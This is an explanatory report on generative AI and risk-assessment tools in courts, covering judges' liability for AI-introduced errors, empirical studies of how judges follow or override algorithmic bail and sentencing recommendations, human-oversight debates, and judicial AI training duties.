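To justify reassigning the case, the court considered whether Wingate would have substantial difficulty setting aside findings that had proved wrong, whether returning it to him would damage public respect for the courts, and whether the benefit of a new judge outweighed the work that would have to be repeated. Extracts from the opinion in The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) suggest that his response to the errors harmed him as much as the errors did. He had deleted the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them, and the court thought he might be tempted to prove that his first view had been right.

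The court faulted Wingate for more than the use of AI, finding that he had also misread precedent and accepted the plaintiffs' claims with little analysis of his own. One of the three appeal judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which vacates the injunction and orders the case reassigned. The court imposed no sanction, and Wingate can go on hearing other cases. The plaintiffs lost their injunction, although the false statements came from the judge's chambers. Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and that the law would take effect seven days after the deadline passed or the court refused a rehearing.

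### Disciplinary complaints and honest mistakes

Anyone can complain about a federal judge to the chief judge of the regional appeal court. A council of judges can then censure the judge or temporarily withhold new cases, but only Congress can remove a federal judge from office. The chief judge can dismiss a complaint that directly concerns the merits of a ruling, because that is a matter for appeal.

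State systems differ in detail but draw much the same line between unpopular rulings and misconduct. In Oklahoma, the Council on Judicial Complaints investigates and recommends, and the state's Supreme Court decides. NonDoc's *Legal roundup* (2026) describes the Council's investigation of a Logan County judge whose sentence in a juvenile case had caused public outrage. The Council cleared the judge because the sentence was within the limits set by the legislature. Another Oklahoma judge, Mueller, had been rude to lawyers. According to KGOU (2025), the Council recommended a private reprimand and compulsory education, but the Supreme Court thought that was not enough. Neither complaint concerned AI, but they show that a complainant would need to point to more than an unpopular but lawful sentence.

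The distinction protects judicial independence. If a commission could punish judges for decisions it thought wrong, judges would decide cases to please the commission. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, recommended in 2010 that judges should not face civil or disciplinary liability for how they interpret law, assess facts or weigh evidence, except for malice or gross negligence. Under the American Bar Association's model code for judges, good-faith errors of fact or law are similarly not misconduct.

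Risk scores give judges another reason to want this protection. Suppose the judge releases Mr Hale despite his score of 5 out of 6 for new arrest, and he steals another car. The mistake is public, and the score makes it look as if she was warned. If she detains him when he would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out. A judge who expected punishment for honest errors would have good reason to follow every high score, and would be less likely to use the judgment the law expects of her.

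A judge can still be disciplined for signing an order without reading it, failing to supervise a clerk, or hiding a known error, even if the result is right. Under a California standard in effect since September 2025, judges who use generative AI should take reasonable steps to verify what it produces, including material that others prepare for them. The *Campos* court noted that the standard appears to cover only AI use by judges and their own staff, and added that checking lawyers' draft orders is equally important. A judge who repeatedly ignored such a duty would find it hard to claim honest error.

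So far, appeal courts have treated judges more gently than lawyers. Bonar paid a fine and Leslie lost the right to appear before Georgia's highest court for six months, but the judges who signed the orders received only criticism or instructions. CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that in another Georgia case, the Court of Appeals called it "regrettable" that the trial court had missed the errors in a lawyer's draft. Judges and lawyers are treated differently partly because courts can sanction lawyers who appear before them, whereas disciplining a judge normally requires separate proceedings.

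### Suing the judge

American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously or made a terrible mistake. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court protected an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter without holding a hearing. The immunity does not cover acts that are not judicial or acts in the complete absence of jurisdiction.

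In *Phillips v. Parlade*, T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada state judge who had ruled on his motions in a family case. He alleged that she had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence" with no human thought (Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*). He argued that the first exception to immunity applied because a decision that no human made could not be a judicial act. He also claimed that she had violated his constitutional right to a fair tribunal.

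A federal court dismissed the case in August 2026 without permission to file it again. According to FindLaw, Judge Gloria Navarro held that Parlade's decision on the motions was a judicial act in her official capacity. This follows from *Stump*, under which whether an act is judicial depends on whether judges normally perform it and whether the parties dealt with the judge as a judge. Ruling on a motion meets that test regardless of how the judge reached the ruling.

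The argument had some force, since Phillips was alleging that nobody had judged the case. But if immunity depended on how much thought went into a ruling, any losing party could allege that the judge had not thought at all, and the judge would have to defend herself by giving evidence about her reasoning, which immunity is supposed to prevent. As a result, a judge who did let a chatbot decide a case would also be immune from a damages claim. The losing party would have to appeal instead, and would first have to find out what had happened. Phillips never proved that Parlade had used AI, and the dismissal left that question unanswered.

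The exceptions to judicial immunity mostly concern conduct outside the work of deciding cases, and neither of the two cases below resembles a bad AI-assisted ruling. State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* reports that a federal appeal court refused to dismiss a claim against a Michigan judge over his treatment of a teenager who was in his courtroom for a vocational programme, because he had plausibly not been acting as a judge. Immunity from damages also does not necessarily protect a judge from prosecution. JURIST's *US federal judge rules Wisconsin judge cannot claim immunity* describes how a judge, Dugan, failed to have criminal charges dismissed after prosecutors accused her of helping a man avoid immigration agents.

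### Claims against the state in Italy

Suing the American government instead of the judge seldom helps, because federal law lets the government rely on the judge's immunity. Several civil-law countries separate the state's liability from the judge's, so a victim can receive compensation without suing the judge.

In Italy, a 1988 law lets people sue the state for harm that a judge caused intentionally, through gross negligence or by refusing to rule. The claimant must normally exhaust all appeals first and then has three years to sue. Few claims succeeded under the original law. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that when Italy's highest courts manifestly breach EU law, Italy cannot exclude liability merely because the breach arose from interpreting the law or assessing evidence. Italy broadened the law in 2015.

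Gross negligence now includes manifestly violating the law, distorting the facts or evidence, asserting a fact that the case file indisputably rules out, and ordering someone's detention without giving reasons. If the state pays, it must seek to recover money from the judge if the judge manifestly violated the law or distorted the evidence, either intentionally or through inexcusable negligence. Unless the judge acted intentionally, the state can recover no more than half the judge's annual net salary.

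Many of the errors in Wingate's first order would probably count as gross negligence under this law, since the case file showed who the parties were and what the statute said. An Italian claimant would still have to prove that the errors caused a loss, and the state could answer that Wingate corrected most of them within days. A judge's reliance on a badly calibrated risk score would not make the state liable unless she ignored an obvious warning, because the law excludes liability for the ordinary assessment of evidence. The Italian system improves a victim's chance of payment after a gross error, but it does little when even a careful judge would have missed the error.

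### Errors that a single ruling does not reveal

All these routes depend on somebody noticing an error. An invented citation takes only a few minutes to detect. Anyone who had looked up *Twigg* under the citation given would have found a criminal case called *People v. Mozingo*. CBS News notes that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin has documented more than 1,600 incidents worldwide in which AI hallucinations reached courts or arbitrators. He could compile this list only because each error is visible in a document.

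A skewed risk score leaves nothing comparable to find. Suppose 45% of all released defendants who score 5 for new arrest are arrested again, but only 30% of those under 23 are. Hale's report shows a 5 whichever rate applies to him. The software has added up his points correctly, the facts about him are true, and the judge quotes the score accurately. Even if she releases him and he isn't arrested again, that outcome is consistent with both rates.

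Hale's lawyer would therefore have nothing specific to ask the judge to correct. An appeal court would see that the judge had considered lawful evidence and given her reasons. If a study revealed the skew a year later, the prosecution could rely on the rule that defeated Torres and reply that Hale had not objected at the hearing. That rule is fair when the defendant's lawyer could have looked up a case, but much less fair when the objection would have required the records of thousands of other defendants. An appeal court with power to excuse a late objection should use it here.

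### Logs and disclosure on appeal

Disclosure solves the first part of the problem, which is that parties can't object to a tool they don't know about. If the judge tells both sides before ruling that she has a score or an AI summary, and gives them a copy, they can check it and object in time. Disclosure after the ruling is less useful, but the losing party at least learns what to investigate.

The logs that an auditor needs would also show an appeal court what happened. A log of Hale's hearing could prove that the pending charge came from an outdated database entry. A language model's log should include the instructions, the documents supplied and any later changes to the model's answer. The Fifth Circuit had to rely on Wingate's account of how his clerk used Perplexity. A complete log would have shown whether the clerk asked only for a summary of the docket, and whether the fake Fourth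 Circuit case came from the same session.

In *Loomis* and the Colombian ChatGPT case, a timestamped log and a note the judge had written before seeing the software's output would have been better evidence than the judge's own account. They still could not have shown how much weight the judge gave that output.

Courts must also preserve this material and make it part of the official record, because appeal courts generally consider only that record. In *Campos*, the court decided the appeal without using the letter in which Bonar first cited the fake cases, because the letter was outside the record. In the Mississippi case, the Fifth Circuit could read the original order only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. The court called itself "lucky" that they had.

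Judges have a reasonable objection to disclosing their full AI logs. Their notes, drafts and discussions with clerks are traditionally confidential so that they can test ideas and change their minds, and a record of every question to a chatbot could expose the same kind of thinking. One compromise would be to give the parties any score or summary the judge relied on, but keep the rest of the log sealed unless an appeal court finds a specific reason to open it, such as a citation to a nonexistent case.

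Even a complete log of Hale's hearing would not show that the score overstates the risk for young men. Finding that out takes a study of many hearings, which is work for a court administration or an independent researcher, not for a defendant preparing an appeal. But if such a study existed before the hearing, Hale's lawyer could show it to the judge. If the judge then relied on the score of 5 without addressing the study, that would be an error an appeal court could see.

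## How judges respond to machine recommendations

The rule that judges answer for their rulings assumes that a judge who reviews a system's output can catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested this mostly with risk scores in American criminal courts, where the records include both the software's recommendation and the judge's decision. In the field studies, judges often reject the software's advice, and many of them reject it in the wrong cases. This differs from the usual worry, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

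### Accepting bad advice and overriding good advice

A judge can err by accepting a bad recommendation, for example by detaining Mr Hale on a score inflated by an out-of-date charge, or by overriding a good one, for example by jailing a low-risk defendant because the charge sounds alarming. The override rate, the share of cases in which judges depart from the recommendation, is the easiest measure for a court to collect, but it doesn't show whether judges were right to follow or override the recommendations.

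Suppose three judges each hear 1,000 cases with the same tool, and its advice is wrong in 200 of them.

| | Overrides | Bad advice rejected | Good advice rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Overrides skilfully | 200 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 200 | 40 | 160 | 320 |

Two of these judges each override 20% of the machine's recommendations. One judge's overrides halve the number of wrong decisions compared with following every recommendation, while the other's increase it by 60%.

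To tell such judges apart, researchers need to know what defendants did after release, but they can't know this for defendants who stayed in jail. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the data come from the same decisions that are being evaluated. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The studies must therefore estimate the missing outcomes.

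### How far judges follow a recommendation

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. Nonviolent offenders with low scores were recommended for diversion from jail or prison, but judges were free to ignore the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off, since they differed little except in the recommendation. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion.

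Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change. They found that overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because harsher treatment of people with high scores offset the leniency towards people with low ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

One explanation is that judges had a different goal from the tool's designers. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with the 15 points it would have risen if judges had fully complied. A judge who does not incarcerate a 21-year-old like Hale may have predicted his risk accurately and decided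 that it should not determine the sentence. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for the young.

A change in Kentucky's bail rules separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the change added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*, 13 points counted as moderate and 14 as high, so a single point could determine whether the recommendation applied.

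In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants after a policy introduced recommendations and required judges to consider risk levels. Part of that rise might have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. Albright estimated that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the cut-off.

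Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have identified as low-risk without software. Albright argues that a recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging to the judge because some of the blame goes to whoever designed it. Kentucky judges were just as legally responsible for releases after June 2011 as before, but they behaved as if the recommendation gave them some protection. This is a problem for any rule that relies on personal responsibility to make judges careful.

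Averages like these hide differences between individuals. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) cites qualitative studies in which court staff and judges had mixed opinions of risk scores, and some used them in hearings much more than others.

### Whether overrides improve on the tool

A judge who overrides a recommendation may improve on it or make a worse decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured which was more common, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and on their risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest. The law allowed judges to consider only those two risks, so sympathy for a young defendant was not a valid reason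 to override.

Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The researchers then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who wants to release more people than the tool's designers did, but agrees with the tool about who is riskiest, would match it exactly.

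Some of the people the tool would have released were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done if released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift, which gave every judge a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everybody below a given score. The researchers followed the trend from stricter judges to more lenient ones to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if everybody below that score had been released.

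The judges' choices led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the tool's choices would have. When they overrode the tool, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

Good and bad judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the court could not have told them apart by monitoring override rates. The researchers' method gives a sound estimate of how many judges do worse than the tool, but its estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. A disciplinary body could not use a study like this to prove that a particular judge overrides badly.

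### Facts the tool lacks

Defenders of judicial discretion reply that judges have information the tool lacks. In this city, the judge's report contained facts left out of the scores, including whether the defendant was homeless, exactly what the police alleged, and whether a pretrial officer thought the defendant threatened a victim.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges made good use of facts that the tool lacked. They built statistical models of the better and weaker judges' decisions, using only the facts that the tool also had. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they learned something useful from the rest of the report. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the extra information apparently made their decisions less accurate. These judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warnings that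 pretrial officers had noted. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been charged with a serious violent crime while on release, but misconduct rates did not detectably change.

The reply is therefore correct for one judge in ten, at least in this city. Judges there usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. Judges who hear proper arguments from both sides might learn more that is useful.

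There is also good evidence that unusual decisions often have a factual basis. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 misdemeanour bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The study did not test machine advice. For each magistrate, the researchers computed every simple decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) that predicted the magistrate's rulings well. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings fitted none of these trees. The researchers then read the hearing records for a sample of these unexplained rulings. Every ruling in the sample came from an error in the data or forms, a charge from outside the county, or a detail of the case missing from the database.

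Hale's out-of-date pending charge is the same sort of problem, and a judge can ask about it, which the software can't do. But the Harris County study did not measure whether the magistrates' unusual rulings turned out well. It found that different magistrates reached the same result in similar cases only about 55% of the time, while the same magistrate did so 76% of the time. Two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. For someone of Hale's age, which magistrate hears the case could matter more than any fact the database had missed.

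### The randomized trial in Dane County

Unlike these studies, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly assigned the advice itself. It used the PSA, which is also the source of Hale's scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the data, described the trial as the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. In a random half of first hearings, the judge received the PSA report and a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signature, without payment, or to require cash bail. In the other half, the judge decided without the report, but the researchers still calculated what it would have recommended.

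Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Their counts give the following rates of agreement between the judge and the PSA.

| PSA recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature release | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

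Seeing the PSA report moved the judge's decision towards its recommendation in about one case in 18. In most cases where the judge agreed with the recommendation, he or she would have done so without seeing it, which is another reason to distrust override rates. A court that looked only at the last column might conclude that the judge relied on the PSA in three-quarters of cases.

Random assignment also avoids much of the selective labels problem. Suppose 750 people in each group would stay out of trouble if they were released on a signature. Nobody can observe that total, but random assignment makes it roughly equal in the two groups. If the judge releases 600 of those people in one group and 620 in the other, the judge needlessly demands cash bail from 20 fewer people in the second group. The difference would still be 20 if the total were 700.

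The researchers found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. The judge made about as many wrong decisions with the PSA as without it, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. The result was similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants. The judge also did not become detectably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

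Used alone, the PSA would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have led to cash bail for more people who did not need it. For new violent arrests, the judge's unaided decisions were preferable if needless bail was counted as at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63 times. The researchers found no weighting that clearly favoured the PSA.

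This result can be reconciled with the mid-Atlantic study, in which the tool outperformed most judges, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well the tool ranked defendants. The Dane County comparison also depended on the point at which the recommendation switches from release to cash bail, which the county's formula set more strictly than the judge did. A tool can rank defendants well and still produce poor recommendations if its cut-off is wrong. The tools also differed, since the mid-Atlantic city had developed and updated its own using data on local defendants, while the PSA is a national instrument.

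Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated when a judge should see the recommendation. For preventing new arrests, the best rule was to show it only if both numerical scores were relatively high and the report carried a violence flag. Hale has no flag, so his judge would not see the recommendation. This rule would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point.

The trial has limits. The published analysis uses interim data from about 40% of the enrolled cases, and cash bail is not the same as detention, because some defendants pay it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) adds that a judge's responsiveness may depend on the design of the experiment. A judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may treat it differently from one who sees it in every case.

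### Automation bias and the effect of warnings

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, March 2026) reviews research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. It separates three questions that people often treat as one, though a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it.

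The evidence Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed is mixed on whether tools predict better than judges. In the study most favourable to the tools, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. In simulations, an algorithm could have cut pretrial misconduct by up to 24.7%, or incarceration by up to 41.9%. But nobody has shown that judges would achieve those gains by receiving the algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that giving judges risk scores has had modest effects at most. They found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much, and think this should ease fears of automation bias.

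The review's conclusion is reasonable for obedience in general, since judges who override more than half of a tool's recommendations to detain are not following it blindly. It is less reassuring about errors, because a judge who overrides at random still accepts most of the bad advice. The review also mainly covers American risk scores and leaves out research and drafting tools.

Laboratory experiments show that wrong advice can lead people to the wrong answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants assessed legal cases from testimony, with support from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Those who gave their own judgment before seeing wrong advice were more accurate than those who saw it first. When the advice was right, seeing it first appeared to help in one experiment, but the effect was not significant in a second, larger one. The participants were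 not judges deciding real cases, but the result supports the optional Quebec checklist, which asks whether judges formed their own analysis before consulting a tool.

Written cautions, which Wisconsin has required since *Loomis*, look like a cheaper safeguard. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested such cautions on 878 Americans with jury experience. They decided bail in 50 past cases where the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

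The warnings changed how likely participants thought reoffending was and how confident they felt, but not whether they granted bail. Participants did not get better at spotting the defendants who went on to reoffend. Plainer wording made essentially no difference, nor did telling participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and a reward for correct answers, participants followed the machine's advice less, but they were more likely to reject it when it was closer to the truth.

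Judges have more experience than jurors and might use the cautions better. But a judge who responds by trusting every score less will reject good advice along with bad.

### Language models

A judge can compare a risk score with her own view of the case, but a language model's summary may be the source of that view. If the summary of a 55-page file omits a payment, the judge has nothing to override because she does not know the payment exists. Forming her own opinion first would protect her, but she would have to read the file, which the summary was supposed to spare her. The fact that judges often depart from risk scores is therefore weak evidence that they will catch a language model's omissions.

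Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model as a replacement for the judge in the Dane County cases. They gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the same facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between signature release and cash bail. It was harsher than the judge and more often chose cash bail unnecessarily. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the test did not use a language model's ability to read long documents. No judge saw Llama 3's answers, so the test does not show how judges respond to them.

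In *Campos* and in Hannah Payne's case, the lawyers on both sides and the judge all missed invented citations. But these cases became public because the errors got through, so we can't infer from them how often judges and clerks catch such errors in time.

### Judges as the human overseers

The EU AI Act requires institutions that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could give this role to the judges who use the system, since they already review every output and decide whether to follow it. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examines judges' responsibilities, skills, motives and biases and finds that oversight is too big a task for them alone. Banks proposes a different way of involving judges that would meet the Act's requirements and protect judicial values more reliably.

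The American field studies are consistent with this. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges lacked the skill to tell good advice from bad, and their daily work would not have shown them this, because a judge who needlessly detains someone never sees the mistake. The better and worse judges had spent similar lengths of time on the bench, but the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

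Judges' motives can also interfere with their oversight of the tool. They may follow a recommendation because doing so protects them, as Albright's results suggest, and public pressure can strengthen that motive. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

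Banks's article covers selective adherence, a bias toward following advice when it fits what one already believes. This bias may have occurred in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac found that, in the courts where risk scores had most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities in those courts grew after the state adopted the tool, partly for this reason and partly because black defendants had higher scores. An overseer who corrects a tool only for some defendants can make it less fair.

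*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Banks's. It argues that responsibility should not rest only with judges, who may lack full control over the systems, and recommends dedicated oversight bodies. Such a body could look for patterns across thousands of cases.

### Oversight as an excuse for a faulty tool

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of these tools. He argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, so requiring oversight does harm by making a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. The requirement also shifts blame for the tool's errors from the agency that bought it and the company that built it to the employee who was supposed to catch them.

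The Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning in *Loomis* is open to this criticism because the court relied partly on judges and written cautions to make a score whose calculation was secret acceptable. Cautions of that kind did not change the decisions of Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants. If judges respond in the same way, the cautions made it easier for the court to approve COMPAS but did not make the tool safer to use.

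The Dane County findings partly answer Green. The judge there repeatedly rejected the PSA's harsher recommendations, so human review spared defendants some needless cash bail. But the judge decided just as accurately without seeing the PSA, so the county could have protected those defendants equally well by not providing it.

Green would keep human oversight but require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the people overseeing it can correct its errors. The public could then review that evidence. For a court, this means testing judges and software together, because a tool that predicts well in a validation study may still not improve judges' decisions.

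## What training judges receive and whether it works

Banks doubts that judges can oversee these systems alone, but courts usually respond to weak oversight by training the people who do it. Training can realistically aim to teach judges what a system's output means, how often it is wrong, and when to ignore it. No course can enable them to audit the system, because they would still lack the data, the code and the time.

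### What a judge needs to learn

The Federal Judicial Center, which educates US federal judges, published the 2023 guide by Baker and colleagues as teaching material. The guide opens with four questions that every judge should be able to answer. How is the court using AI? Does the person who decides the facts understand the system's strengths, limits and risks? Is the system reliable and relevant to the issue, and does its use comply with the Constitution and the rules of evidence? Did a human or an algorithm make the decision?

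Baker and colleagues also want judges to ask how often the system gives false positives and false negatives, whether it works as well in real use as it did in testing, and whether it is "brittle", meaning it cannot adapt to circumstances its training did not cover.

These questions lead to five things a judge can learn without an audit. The table applies them to Mr Hale's risk score for new arrest and to a legal research memo that a language model wrote.

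| What to learn | Hale's risk score | The research memo |
|---|---|---|
| What the output measures | The risk of a new arrest before trial, which is not the same as the risk of a new crime | A likely answer to the question asked, not proof that no other precedent exists |
| Error rates | How many released defendants with a 5 stayed out of trouble | How often such memos misstate a case or leave out an important one |
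| Where somebody tested it | Many other courts, and perhaps this county | Perhaps a different area of law, or an older version of the model |
| Known failures | Out-of-date court records | Invented citations and missed precedents |
| When to set it aside | A fact behind the score is wrong, or nobody has validated the score locally | The judge cannot confirm the point in the original source |

Error rates are the hardest of these to teach, because a single tool has several error rates. Suppose a county releases 1,000 defendants, and the tool flagged 100 of them by scoring them 5 or 6 for new arrest. Police later arrest 40 of those 100 and 150 of the other 900. The supplier can truthfully say that the tool wrongly flagged only 7% of the people who were not arrested (60 of 810). Hale's lawyer can equally say that 60% of the people it flagged were not arrested (60 of 100). A critic could add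 that it missed 79% of the people who were arrested (150 of 190).

A judge who knows Hale scored 5 needs the lawyer's figure, because it describes people with high scores. The supplier's figure is more useful to an administrator choosing between tools. A judge who has not learned the difference could hear "7% error rate" and conclude that Hale is 93% likely to be arrested again.

The guide's examples, which include driverless cars, facial recognition and online shopping, are dated. It has no chapter on language models that write memos and summaries, and it describes all the AI of its time as good at only one task. A judge who uses a chatbot for research, summaries and drafting needs a separate error rate for each. Williams (2026) warns in *From Process to Evidence* that a tool that performs well on one legal task may fail on another in ways the user may not see.

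### How many judges have had training

The survey of federal judges that Judge Rodriguez co-wrote, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), also covered training. The researchers, most of them at Northwestern University, drew a random sample of 502 from a list of 1,738 serving judges, taking the same proportion from each type of court. They emailed the sample a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22%) replied.

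About 22% of respondents used an AI tool at least once a week, while 38% had never used any of the 12 listed tools. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Two judges said they used AI to make decisions. Fifteen said they did not use AI in their work, although they had just reported using one of the listed tools. Jaitley and colleagues think this may be an oversight or a sign of infrequent use. Some may also not have realised that a feature in their usual research service counted as AI, a misunderstanding that even a short course would correct.

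Of the 108 judges who answered the question about training, 31 had attended a course from the court administration. Another 11 had been offered one but had not gone, 49 said there had been no training, and 17 were not sure. Most judges who were offered a course attended, so the main shortage seems to be of courses, not of interest. Attendance was 40% among magistrate judges, who handle many bail hearings, and 17% among district judges, who preside over most federal trials.

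Nearly four in five judges did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI or worried about it. Only six appeal judges took part. Even if the 108 judges were a random sample, the true share who had attended training could be from about 20% to 37%. The survey is reasonable evidence that most federal judges had no training at the end of 2025, but weak evidence for any exact figure.

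State courts vary widely in the AI training they give judges, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). New Jersey has built its own AI system and trains judges to use it. California's Judicial Council told trial courts to write AI policies but offers judges no AI training, so the courts in Contra Costa, Calaveras, San Francisco and Santa Clara counties made training compulsory themselves. Los Angeles has a training programme but no written rule. Cook County, which includes Chicago, had not begun to offer judges guidance.

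Judges anywhere in the United States can take a free course from the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that supports state judiciaries. It covers the basics of AI and the ethics of using it. Rodriguez has taken it and recommends it to beginners, but he told Law360 that courts had been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI tools and training judges to use them.

Training was probably rarer worldwide in late 2023, when UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, surveyed people who work in justice systems. UNESCO (2024) reports that 93% were familiar with AI and 44% had used it for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. The 9% covers both guidelines and training, so the share whose organisation provided training may have been lower. UNDP's *Asia Pacific risks widening justice gaps without action* describes the 9% as the share who had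 "received" training or guidance, but a person whose organisation runs a course may never take it.

*Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports that the survey had 563 respondents from 96 countries. They came from UNESCO's own network and included prosecutors, lawyers and researchers, so the results do not describe judges in general. The results are also three years old. UNESCO has since launched a free online course on AI and the rule of law with the University of Oxford (SUFE Academic Newsletter, *UNESCO and University of Oxford launch a free global course on AI*).

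### Legal duties to provide training

The stricter of the EU AI Act's two training duties, Article 26(2), requires a deployer, such as a court administration, to have competent and trained people oversee a high-risk system. If a court has its judges oversee a risk-scoring system, they must be competent and trained, so offering them a course is not enough.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed that duty until 2 December 2027. For systems in use before that date, courts have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly.

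The weak duty, Article 4, already applies and covers AI systems of every risk level. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering people's existing knowledge and how they will use the system. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Commission wanted to remove the direct duty, but the European Parliament refused, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

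EU lawmakers justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller businesses, which is a poor reason to expect less of a court. A court administration could now argue that it complies by circulating a guide, whether or not judges understand it. Article 26(2) will partly fill this gap for risk scores. A chatbot that a judge uses only to organise her notes would probably not count as high-risk, so only Article 4 would apply.

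Before Article 4 was amended, Gültekin-Várkonyi interpreted it as requiring an organisation to assess an AI system's risks and benefits, find out what its staff already know, and build a curriculum on that basis. That is still a sensible plan for a court. A court following it then would have had few examples to copy, because the EU's public collection of AI-literacy practices included none involving a legal AI system. The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples, which could help.

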